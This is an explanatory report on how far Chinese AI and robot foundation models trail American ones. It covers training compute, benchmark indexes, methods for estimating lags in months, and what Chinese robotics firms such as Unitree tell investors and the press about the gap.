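# How far China trails the United States in AI models, training data and computing power, and what this means for its robots

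## What is being compared?

China and the United States produce most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and companies in both countries now put such models into robots. The US has usually been ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the top of its capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from an American developer. Robotics is more mixed. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026) describes the common view that the US leads in software and China in hardware. Readers need to know what the models are, what developers make them from, and what people mean by "behind" to judge such claims.

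### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and the training software nudges the parameters after each batch of guesses to make the errors smaller. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A rule of thumb ties the three quantities together:

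training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the rule. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which by the rule implies about 36 trillion tokens of text.

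A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore faces a trade: twice the parameters means half the data. Neither can fully stand in for the other. Researchers often describe a language model's prediction error with a formula of the form

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If N grows while D stays put, the last term stays put too, and the error stops falling well above its floor, E. The formula also implies diminishing returns, since each further cut in error costs more compute than the one before.

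A model's ability depends largely on these quantities, but also on how the developer uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from the US company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. It calls both estimates speculative, but if they are roughly right, GPT-5 used less than a seventh of the compute and still scored slightly higher, 150 against 147. Training methods matter too. Since September 2024 the best models have been "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year in that time, against 6 for models without reasoning. A lab can also take a shortcut through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

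### The two parts of a robot's AI

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. In a humanoid robot, it has two main parts. The motion control model keeps the robot balanced and moving, and the robot foundation model determines what the robot should do from camera images and a person's request.

Chinese companies call the motion control model the "cerebellum" and the robot foundation model the "brain" or "embodied large model". The robot maker Unitree's share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), defines the cerebellum as the model that gives a robot stable, complex and fast-reacting movement, and the brain as the model that lets it understand, decide and plan.

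Suppose someone tells a humanoid robot to clear a table. Many robots would handle this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a model as a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ consists of the camera images, the words "clear the table", and the robot's sense of its own body, such as its current joint angles. The output Aₜ is a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions.

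Clearing a table takes many chunks, so some systems split the work between a slow model and a fast one. The slow model looks at the scene and picks a subtask, such as "put the cup on the tray". The fast model turns that into motion. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement and identifies judging whether a subtask has succeeded as its weakest point. If the system wrongly judges that the cup is on the tray, the robot will move on to the next subtask.

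The chunk is a block of numbers. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), a VLA for humanoids, it covers 100 time steps with 26 control values at each, so a single prediction holds 2,600 numbers. A lower layer of control has to turn these into motor currents and, on a humanoid, also maintain balance. As the arm reaches for the cup, the robot's centre of mass shifts forward, and the motion control model has to adjust the hips, knees and ankles to keep the robot upright.

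If the plate is out of reach, the robot must also walk. *HODAgent* (2026) shows how a command to walk passes down through the layers on Unitree's G1 humanoid. The top layer specifies a distance or turning angle. The middle layer breaks this into short, limited motion commands. The bottom layer converts these into target positions for the whole body and continuously corrects the movement using sensor feedback. The cycle then repeats with new camera images until the table is clear.

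The layers also run at different speeds. Kadam and Parsa note that VLAs often compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. Partly for this reason, VLAs predict actions in chunks. Some developers add a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the robot's actions.

A video of a humanoid dancing or running mainly shows its motion control. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that humanoids in 2026 can complete half marathons but struggle to navigate a street on their own and cannot do tasks that need dexterity. They mostly lack generalization, which is the ability to handle tasks, objects or places that were not in the training data. For example, a robot that can clear the table in its developer's laboratory may fail to do so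 in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### The main actors

| Company | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | General-purpose lab; GPT models |
| Anthropic | US | General-purpose lab; Claude models |
| Google DeepMind | US (Google's AI lab, with headquarters in London) | Gemini models, and Gemini Robotics models for robots |
| Moonshot | China | General-purpose lab; Kimi models |
| DeepSeek | China | General-purpose lab; V and R series of open-weight models |
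| Alibaba | China | Internet company; Qwen models |
| Z.ai | China | General-purpose lab; GLM models |
| Unitree | China | Four-legged and humanoid robots |
| AgiBot | China | Humanoid robots, robot models and training data |
| UBTech | China | Humanoid robots and models to run them |
| Tesla | US | Carmaker developing a humanoid, Optimus |
| Figure | US | Start-up building humanoids |
| Spirit AI | China | Start-up developing robot foundation models |
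| X Square | China | Start-up developing robot foundation models |
| Galaxea | China | Start-up developing robots and robot foundation models |
| Physical Intelligence | US | Start-up developing robot foundation models, the π series |
| Skild AI | US | Start-up developing one model for many kinds of robot |
| Generalist | US | Start-up developing robot foundation models |
| Nvidia | US | Chipmaker; also the GR00T robot foundation models |

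These groups overlap. Unitree is known for its hardware, but ChinaTalk reports that it planned to spend nearly half of the 4.2 billion yuan (about $608 million) it sought from its 2026 share sale on training AI models. DeepSeek bought about 141 million yuan of Unitree's shares as a strategic investor, according to the allotment notice in the China Securities Journal (2026).

### Three ways to state a gap

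The simplest way to compare models is by the difference in their scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that on December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on an index of AI progress and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The difference of 31 points means little to anyone who does not know the index. It would also be a mistake to call Kimi 8% less capable, because a point on such an index is not a fixed quantity of ability.

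A lag measures the gap in months, from when a US model first reaches a given level of ability to when a Chinese model reaches it. The lag also grows each day between releases. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag at that point was about two months. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, or about three months, although Kimi itself had not changed. A published lag therefore needs a date and a note on whether the author measured it at a model's release or later.

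This kind of lag is backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes it from a forward-looking gap, which is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level and can be much longer. The size of the lag also depends on the index used. For Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of under two months on one popular index and more than four months on another.

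A ratio of resources compares what developers have to work with, such as chips, money or training compute. A large ratio can accompany a small difference in ability, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because developers differ in skill and method. For example, GPT-5 and an updated version of Qwen3 came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 14 times as much training compute, yet it scored only about four points higher.

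Scores and lags can even seem to move in different directions. In this invented example, the best Chinese model always matches the best US score of six months earlier:

| Date | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | – | – | – |
| July, year 1 | 104 | 100 | 4 points | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 110 | 104 | 6 points | 6 months |
| July, year 2 | 118 | 110 | 8 points | 6 months |
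| January, year 3 | 128 | 118 | 10 points | 6 months |

China keeps pace in this example, staying six months behind, but the difference in points grows because US progress speeds up, from 4 points in the first half-year to 10 in the last. Someone who looked only at the difference would conclude that China was falling further behind. Progress has also sped up in reality, with the top score on Epoch AI's index rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag amounts to 7 points; at 6 points a year it would be only 3.

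### Three comparisons that are often confused

Comparing China with the United States means setting the best models, or the total resources, of one country against those of the other. But a figure used for this purpose may come from a different comparison. Raschka, for example, compares open-weight models with closed ones, and his figure for Kimi also serves as a figure for China only because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. He puts Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, about six months behind, further back than Kimi.

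Robots in every country are far less capable in the physical world than chatbots are with text, so this gap is separate from the one between China and the United States. Robot models are also much smaller, with most recent VLAs having 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. When the head of a Chinese robotics company says that robot brains are still immature, that is evidence of a Chinese lag only if American ones are more mature. A lag of some months in language models also does not automatically carry over to robots. Many VLAs start from a model that has already learned from images and text, but developers also need robot data and working machines, and China's position there may be quite different.

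People easily mistake a comparison between one firm and its rivals for a comparison between countries. Unitree has put most of its research money into hardware, and ChinaTalk notes that observers often cite the company as proof that China is strong in robot hardware and weaker in the AI that controls it. Unitree plans to spend about 673 million yuan a year on AI models, well below the 1.75 billion yuan that MiniMax, a Chinese developer of general-purpose models, spent on research and development in 2025. Because both companies are Chinese, the gap is some evidence of Unitree's priorities but very little evidence of how far China trails the United States.

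## What do Chinese robotics firms say about the gap?

Chinese robotics executives often say that robot brains are not yet good enough. They usually compare robot AI with language AI, or a robot's brain with its body, and less often compare China directly with the United States. Nearly all of these executives have shares, robots, training data or processors to sell.

### What Unitree tells investors

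Unitree assesses the gap in detail in its 2026 prospectus for a Shanghai share listing. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks and also persuade them to buy, and Unitree describes its models rather differently when it is warning than when it is persuading.

In its list of risks, Unitree writes that robot foundation models are still being researched and tested worldwide. Their generalization is limited, and developers have yet to prove them stable and reliable. Unitree says this is why it had not put its own general-purpose model into its robots at scale by the end of 2025, although it was testing the model in its own factory and at other pilot sites. Of the twelve core technologies Unitree lists, ten are in mass production, including motion control, cooling and joint design, and a shock-resistant gearbox is in trial production. Unitree still classes only the robot foundation model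 as "basic research".

Unitree is more specific about its own position, though it does not compare China with the United States. It spent about 50 million yuan on research and development in 2023, 70 million in 2024 and 145 million in 2025, and concedes that this was modest next to some other companies in the industry. At first it spent the money mainly on robots' bodies and motion control. It stepped up work on the brain only in 2024, and the brain's share of the research budget stayed fairly small through 2025. Unitree had also not yet collected real-world data or trained robots in factories on a large scale. It says this was because the industry had not settled on a technical approach or worked out which data and settings mattered. It also says that Wang Xingxing, its founder, chief executive and chief technology officer, spends research money more effectively because he has worked on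 robots since 2013.

Unitree also warns about Tesla in the prospectus. It credits Tesla with AI resources, the ability to mass-produce and manage a supply chain, and factories of its own where it can put robots to work. It expects direct competition once Tesla produces its Optimus humanoid commercially. The warning compares Unitree with one rival, and AI is only one of the strengths it lists for Tesla. Elsewhere, Unitree credits some large Chinese technology companies with strengths in AI as well. The warning is therefore better evidence that Unitree fears much larger competitors than evidence that it thinks China is behind.

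Unitree sounds more confident about its research on robot foundation models, which it places in the industry's "leading tier", mainly because of two open-source models. The first, released in September 2025, combines a world model with a model that chooses movements. The second, released in January 2026, is a VLA. Unitree reports that this single model completed 12 different tasks on real robots, but it gives no success rates or rivals' results on the same tasks. It also describes a trial in early 2026 in which it used a third model to assemble joint motors in its own factory.

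Unitree's claim to a leading place is hard to reconcile with other statements in the same document. The company writes that robot foundation models have no settled competitive order yet, so it is unclear what a leading tier would be. It also lists training on large amounts of data from real robots among its strengths, but under its weaknesses it calls its real-world data collection relatively small. Both descriptions could fit the same data, since "large" has no fixed meaning, but an investor who read only one of them would get the wrong impression.

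Unitree's review of its industry, which is more than 30 pages long, does not explicitly compare Chinese and American models, training data or computing power. Unitree does say that China leads the world in some areas of robot hardware, and that foreign humanoid makers are mostly still building prototypes, running pilots and delivering small numbers of robots. It also credits Boston Dynamics, Tesla and Figure with early work in research and commercial use that gave the industry an important reference.

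Unitree profiles eight competitors, all of them robot makers. It leaves out Physical Intelligence, Skild AI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, whose models would be an obvious benchmark for a Chinese robot brain. It compares itself with its peers on production volume, the pace of new products, motion control and open-source software, and argues that no single technical indicator can capture a robot company's strength. That may be true, but it also lets Unitree avoid giving a figure for how good its robot brain is. These omissions don't show whether China has caught up in models.

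Unitree says that robots' onboard processors and power systems remain a weak point for the whole industry. It also warns that tighter US export controls could disrupt its technical cooperation and its supply of imported parts, which account for about a fifth of its spending on materials. Neither statement shows how much computing power Unitree or an American rival has for training.

Unitree's budget gives a better idea of its priorities. It planned to divide the money from the share sale as follows:

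| Project | Amount (million yuan) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot models | 2,022.5 | 48% |
| Robot bodies | 1,109.7 | 26% |
| Factory | 624.1 | 15% |
| New products | 445.4 | 11% |
| Total | 4,201.7 | 100% |

The model project alone would cost more than seven times what Unitree spent on all its research from 2023 to 2025. Unitree also promises to spend more on collecting data and on training robots in real workplaces. The prospectus only describes planned spending, but the size of the plan fits Unitree's admission that it started late on its robots' brains. Unitree is mainly trying to close the gap between its own robots' brains and their bodies.

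Wang is hopeful in a letter to investors at the front of the prospectus. Wang describes 2026 as the eve of a worldwide breakthrough in AI and embodied AI, and invites investors to help achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

### What executives told Reuters

Reuters interviewed founders and top executives at five Chinese robotics firms, along with industry analysts, for a story published on November 2, 2026. According to the story, carried by The Business Times as *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026), American companies lead in some advanced robot AI systems. X Square and other Chinese developers hope to challenge them by drawing on China's strength in manufacturing and on training data collected in real settings.

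This compares China with the United States only loosely. Reuters reports an American lead in "some" systems and blends the executives' views with those of the analysts, so it is unclear who holds this view and how firmly. Talk of challenging the Americans implies that they are ahead but doesn't show by how much.

The article quotes Gao Yang, a co-founder of Spirit AI, as saying that "the brain is indeed the weakest link in the complete robotics stack." The "stack" is the hardware and software layers that make up a robot, so Gao is comparing the brain with the robot's other parts rather than with American AI. How weak the brain looks depends partly on how good those parts are. If a Chinese and an American robot had equally capable brains but the Chinese one had better motors and balance, its brain would stand out more as the weak point, even though China would not be behind in AI.

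In June, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported that Spirit AI described its model as the first from China to top RoboArena, a global leaderboard for robot models. The result compares one firm's model with those of other firms, although the headline presents it as a contest between nations. It is also compatible with Gao's remark, because even the best robot brain available may be the weakest part of the robot that uses it.

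### Robot AI compared with language AI

Other executives contrast robots with chatbots. Chen (2026), in *China's robot firms' lament*, reported from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that Chinese robotics companies have neither enough data nor a good "brain". The two executives whom Chen cites were describing problems across the field, not admitting that China trails the United States.

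Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president of AgiBot, said that developers have far less data about the physical world than is available for training language models. Yao called this a bottleneck in training world models, which developers expect the next generation of humanoids to use for navigation. American developers also lack a ready-made record of the physical world, so Yao's remark does not suggest that China is worse off.

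Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, chairs its robotics spin-off, Ace Robotics. In an interview on July 18, during the conference, Wang said the most critical challenge was to join hardware, data, models and real-world uses into a loop. Ideally, robots at work would produce data, the data would improve the model, and the better model would make robots useful in more places. Wang said too few robots are working in real settings for this to happen.

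Wang also argued that developers must design a robot's hardware together with the way they collect its data. Much of today's data comes from people demonstrating tasks, and a recording of a person folding a shirt with ten fingers may be of limited use to a robot with two simple grippers. Wang was explaining here what holds robots back, without ranking China, its robots or Ace Robotics against anyone.

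Zhang Jianzhong is chairman and chief executive of Moore Threads, a Chinese developer of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train AI. According to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026), Zhang told the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 that foundation models for embodied AI are "at least five years behind" those for language. Zhang was comparing two kinds of AI, and the same lag would apply to American robot models. If shortened to "Chinese robot AI is five years behind", the figure could be misread as an estimate of China's lag behind the United States.

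Zhang gave three reasons. The first was that most VLAs have around seven billion parameters, while language models reached the hundred-billion level years ago. The second was computing power, since many teams can train a VLA with a few dozen GPUs or even a few. Zhang considered the shortage of data an even greater problem. Language models can learn from existing text, but robots need examples of precise movements, changing light and weather, and soft objects that bend, which are much harder to obtain.

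The five-year figure is reasonable as a comparison of size. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, so robot models with about seven billion in 2026 are more than five years behind on that measure. But parameter count is a rough guide to ability. Developers have since learned to make small language models much more capable, and a robot model has to respond quickly, which is a reason to keep it small. The figure should therefore not be read as a forecast of when robots will match chatbots.

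Gordon Cheng, a professor at the Technical University of Munich who also spoke at the conference, questioned whether robots need to follow the same path. He has had robots watch people slice bread and sort oranges so that the robots learn the purpose of a task as well as the movements, and he said robots trained this way do not need a lot of data. If that holds for a wide range of work, being years behind in scale would matter less than Zhang suggests.

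### What the speakers stand to gain

Unitree's admissions are probably the most reliable statements of the group. A company has little reason to tell investors that it has collected little data or that its robot brain is still basic research unless this is true, and it may face legal claims if it hides such facts. Unitree benefits more from describing models worldwide as immature, because it is not late if nobody has widely deployed a robot foundation model.

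Unitree's claim to be in the leading tier deserves the least trust, because it helps sell the shares and Unitree offers no comparative test to support it. Wang Xingxing directly owns about 24% of the company, and CITIC Securities, the listing's sponsor and lead underwriter, owns about 4.5% through affiliates. Chinese regulators and the exchange state that they do not vouch for the document's accuracy. Unitree also earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad and lists US trade restrictions among its risks, so it may have a commercial reason not to present itself as a rival to American AI.

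Start-ups, by contrast, need to convince investors that the brain is a hard enough problem to require a lot of money and that their own company is close to solving it. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to figures from the data firm ITjuzi reported by The Business Times. Dermot McGrath, the founder of a technology consultancy in Shanghai, told Reuters that falling hardware prices had convinced robot makers that their profits would come from the brain. Gao, who calls the brain the weakest link, co-founded a company that develops robot brains and so has a commercial interest in that view. Gao could still be right, and Unitree, which made its name with hardware, broadly agrees.

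Competition for money also encourages companies to claim they were first. On June 29, 2026, X Square and AI² Robotics both announced funding rounds that valued them at more than 20 billion yuan. According to Gasgoo's *Who Was First?* (2026), each declared itself the first embodied AI company in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Hong Kong and Guangzhou, to pass that mark, though at most one could be right. A start-up's claim to have the first or best model deserves similar caution until an outside test supports it.

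AgiBot builds robots and also produces training data, so a shortage of data is good for part of its business. Zhang's commercial interest is even clearer, because Moore Threads sells GPUs. Zhang predicted that major advances in robot AI would take clusters of thousands or even tens of thousands of GPUs, and proposed making up for the lack of data partly with synthetic data, which GPUs also generate. For example, they can simulate the sudden change of light when a vehicle leaves a tunnel, which is hard to record often enough in real life.

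Kadam and Parsa, who were surveying research rather than selling chips, support Zhang's claim about size with a similar figure. The prediction about future clusters is less certain because it assumes that robot AI will improve with scale as language AI did. A GPU company would benefit if its customers shared that assumption.

### Where the firms agree and differ

The executives largely agree that robots' AI is less mature than their hardware and that developers lack enough good real-world data. These points are fairly credible because the executives have different interests. Unitree emphasizes hardware, Spirit AI emphasizes models and Moore Threads emphasizes chips, which would give each company a reason to describe the gap differently.

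Chinese robotics firms disagree about what is holding robots back. Yao stresses the shortage of data. Robot makers interviewed for Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) complained about its quality, which varies between suppliers. One concern was that data-collection facilities do not reproduce the complexity of factories. More hours of recordings from such a facility would ease the shortage but might not help a robot work on a real production line.

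Some people in the industry think the focus on data is a mistake. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) reports that a growing number of practitioners regard the shortage as only the most superficial problem. Leading companies now advertise how many hours of data they have, it says, as if 100 million hours would produce general-purpose robots by itself. Wang Xiaogang's argument about the loop supports this view, since data collected apart from the right hardware and real uses may not improve the model much.

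Xiong Youjun, who runs the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, a state-backed research organisation, blames a lack of coordination. He told the World Robot Conference that companies duplicate one another's work and build incompatible systems. Xie Shaofeng, who heads a national standards committee for humanoid robots, said there that robots differ in their sensors, movements and data formats, which leaves the data in separate "silos". If so, China could have a lot of robot data while each company could use only a small part of it. Both men are promoting a remedy that their own institutions would help to provide. Xiong's centre offers shared robot technology to the industry, and Xie's committee works on common standards.

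The price of data helps explain why companies have made different choices. Zhang Haiwei, the founder of a robot firm in Hangzhou, said in Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) that the training data for a single application used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan. Zhang was praising a national pilot base that offers firms shared resources, and Xinhua is a state news agency, so the account may somewhat exaggerate the improvement. But if the figure is roughly right, Unitree's research budget for 2025 would have bought the data for only a handful of applications.

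The firms also differ over when to spend money on collecting data. Unitree waited because it did not know which kind of model would succeed, and data that suits one kind of model or robot may be much less useful for another. Companies already collecting data on a large scale are betting that most of it will remain useful. Waiting saves money if the technology changes, but leaves a company with less experience and less data if it does not.

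Their timelines vary just as much. The head of a leading Chinese developer of robot brains expects humanoids to do most general-purpose tasks on spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but to become useful around the house only much later, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). Experts at the World Robot Conference thought large-scale use could be three to eight years away, depending on the application.

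## How far behind are China's general-purpose models?

Most outside measurements published in 2026 put China's best general-purpose models two to eight months behind the best American models that the public can use. The range is wide mainly because analysts use different tests. One estimate puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, just over two months behind, while another puts it about eight months behind.

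### Combining many benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so analysts combine several into an index. Simply averaging the scores can mislead if not every model was tested on the same benchmarks, because a model that wasn't tested on the hardest ones would look better than it is.

The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI (2026), as the centre is known, deals with this problem by using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models. The chance that a model solves a task is

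p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of results. A task that even strong models fail gets a high δ, and a model that solves it gets credit for that, so skipping hard tests brings no advantage.

CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Scores on a whole benchmark usually differ by less than these 43 percentage points, because some tasks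 are easy for both models and others are too hard for both.

A model's overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets, since a model may be excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking. CAISI weighted cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also puts dozens of benchmarks on a common scale.

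### Turning scores into months

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, gives a simple example of a lag calculation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI dates to December 11, 2025. The calculation is then:

June 16, 2026 − December 11, 2025 = 187 days, or about six months

This estimate is imprecise because the best American models can go weeks without improving and then jump ahead. If GLM-5.2 had scored slightly lower, its closest match might have been an older American model, which could have added months to the lag. To reduce this problem, CAISI also fits a straight trend line to each country's leading models and compares the two lines. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

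A different index can pair the same Chinese model with a different American one. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb, uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On that index, GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4 rather than GPT-5.2, a lag of only 3.4 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lag of 2.2 months, whereas CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The release dates are undisputed, so the estimates differ only because they treat different models as equally capable.

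Analysts can also convert points into months by using the average speed of progress, but this is riskier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points in the first months of 2026. It puts the recent pace of the leading models at 14 points a year, which would make eight points equal to about seven months. But Epoch AI directly measured a lag of four months. The two figures would agree if the leading models had been improving by 24 points a year, a pace that a burst of strong American releases could briefly produce.

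### The latest estimates

In the most recent estimate, Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind on December 3, 2026. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the company changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index between versions, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. By the same method, Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

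In a direct comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average covers several generations of models and is not an estimate of the current gap. Epoch AI's separate four-month figure for open-weight models covers only 2026, so the two figures may differ as much because of the period as because of the choice of models.

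CAISI changed its tests between evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it put eight months behind, and GLM-5.2, which it put about six months behind, so the difference may not mean that China gained two months in the spring of 2026. The first evaluation included a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, but the results for GLM-5.2 include no such test. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, released a newer model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, according to NIST.

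*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compares models by the length of the tasks they can do instead of by an index. It uses data from the research group METR, which times how long skilled people take over various tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to this data and found that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people 12 hours, the best open one does so at tasks that take about seven.

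Several groups have measured the gap in cybersecurity separately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which fits the British range.

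It is unclear whether China is further behind in cybersecurity than in general. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall on CAISI's tests, but Epoch AI's two indexes suggest that the gap is larger in cybersecurity.

The test most relevant to robots is a small one on furniture assembly. To measure how well models reason about space, Epoch AI asked them questions about a set of 60 photographs showing three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of construction. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. The result is only a rough guide because the test used so few photographs, and answering questions about furniture is much easier than assembling it.

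| Source | Models behind the frontier | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks | 6 months, from the release dates |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
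| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | Capabilities Index | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in early 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the gap at three to 12 months in *Red Lines* (2026). That range includes nearly every estimate in the table.

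### Why the estimates differ

The difficulty of the tests matters a great deal. These are some of the scores from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, in percent:

| Benchmark | Task | Public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 |
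| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7 | 78.0 |

Both models get almost everything right on the mathematics test, so it can no longer show which is better. GPT-5.5 scores nearly twice as high on the last two tests. An index made up mostly of older, easier tests would therefore show almost none of the large gap that appears on harder ones. For this reason, *Are open models catching up?*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the years since 2022 into eras and judges each era's models by the tests that mattered then, rather than using one fixed set of benchmarks.

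Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI notes that DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12. These counts are weak evidence of how K3 would do on tests that Moonshot left out.

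A model's score on a known benchmark can also rise more than its underlying skill. Its developer may train it on similar problems, or the questions and answers may end up in its training data by accident because people have posted them online. Keeping the test questions private reduces this risk. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones.

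This is weaker evidence than it looks that open models owe part of their scores to training for the tests, because private benchmarks are often newer and harder, and harder tests show larger gaps even when nobody has trained for them. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper American model, scored 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on the private PortBench, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and 44%. The American model's score fell just as sharply, so the drop alone is not enough to conclude that DeepSeek trained for the public test. CTF-Archive also suggests that difficulty matters, because its questions are public and the gap is still large.

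The estimated gap also depends on which models are compared. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares the dates on which open and closed models first pass a given score. A reader calculated in the comments that, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be five months behind if compared with models from November 2025, but eight or nine months behind if compared with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. Someone who replied accepted the calculation and added that some of the thresholds might be judgement calls.

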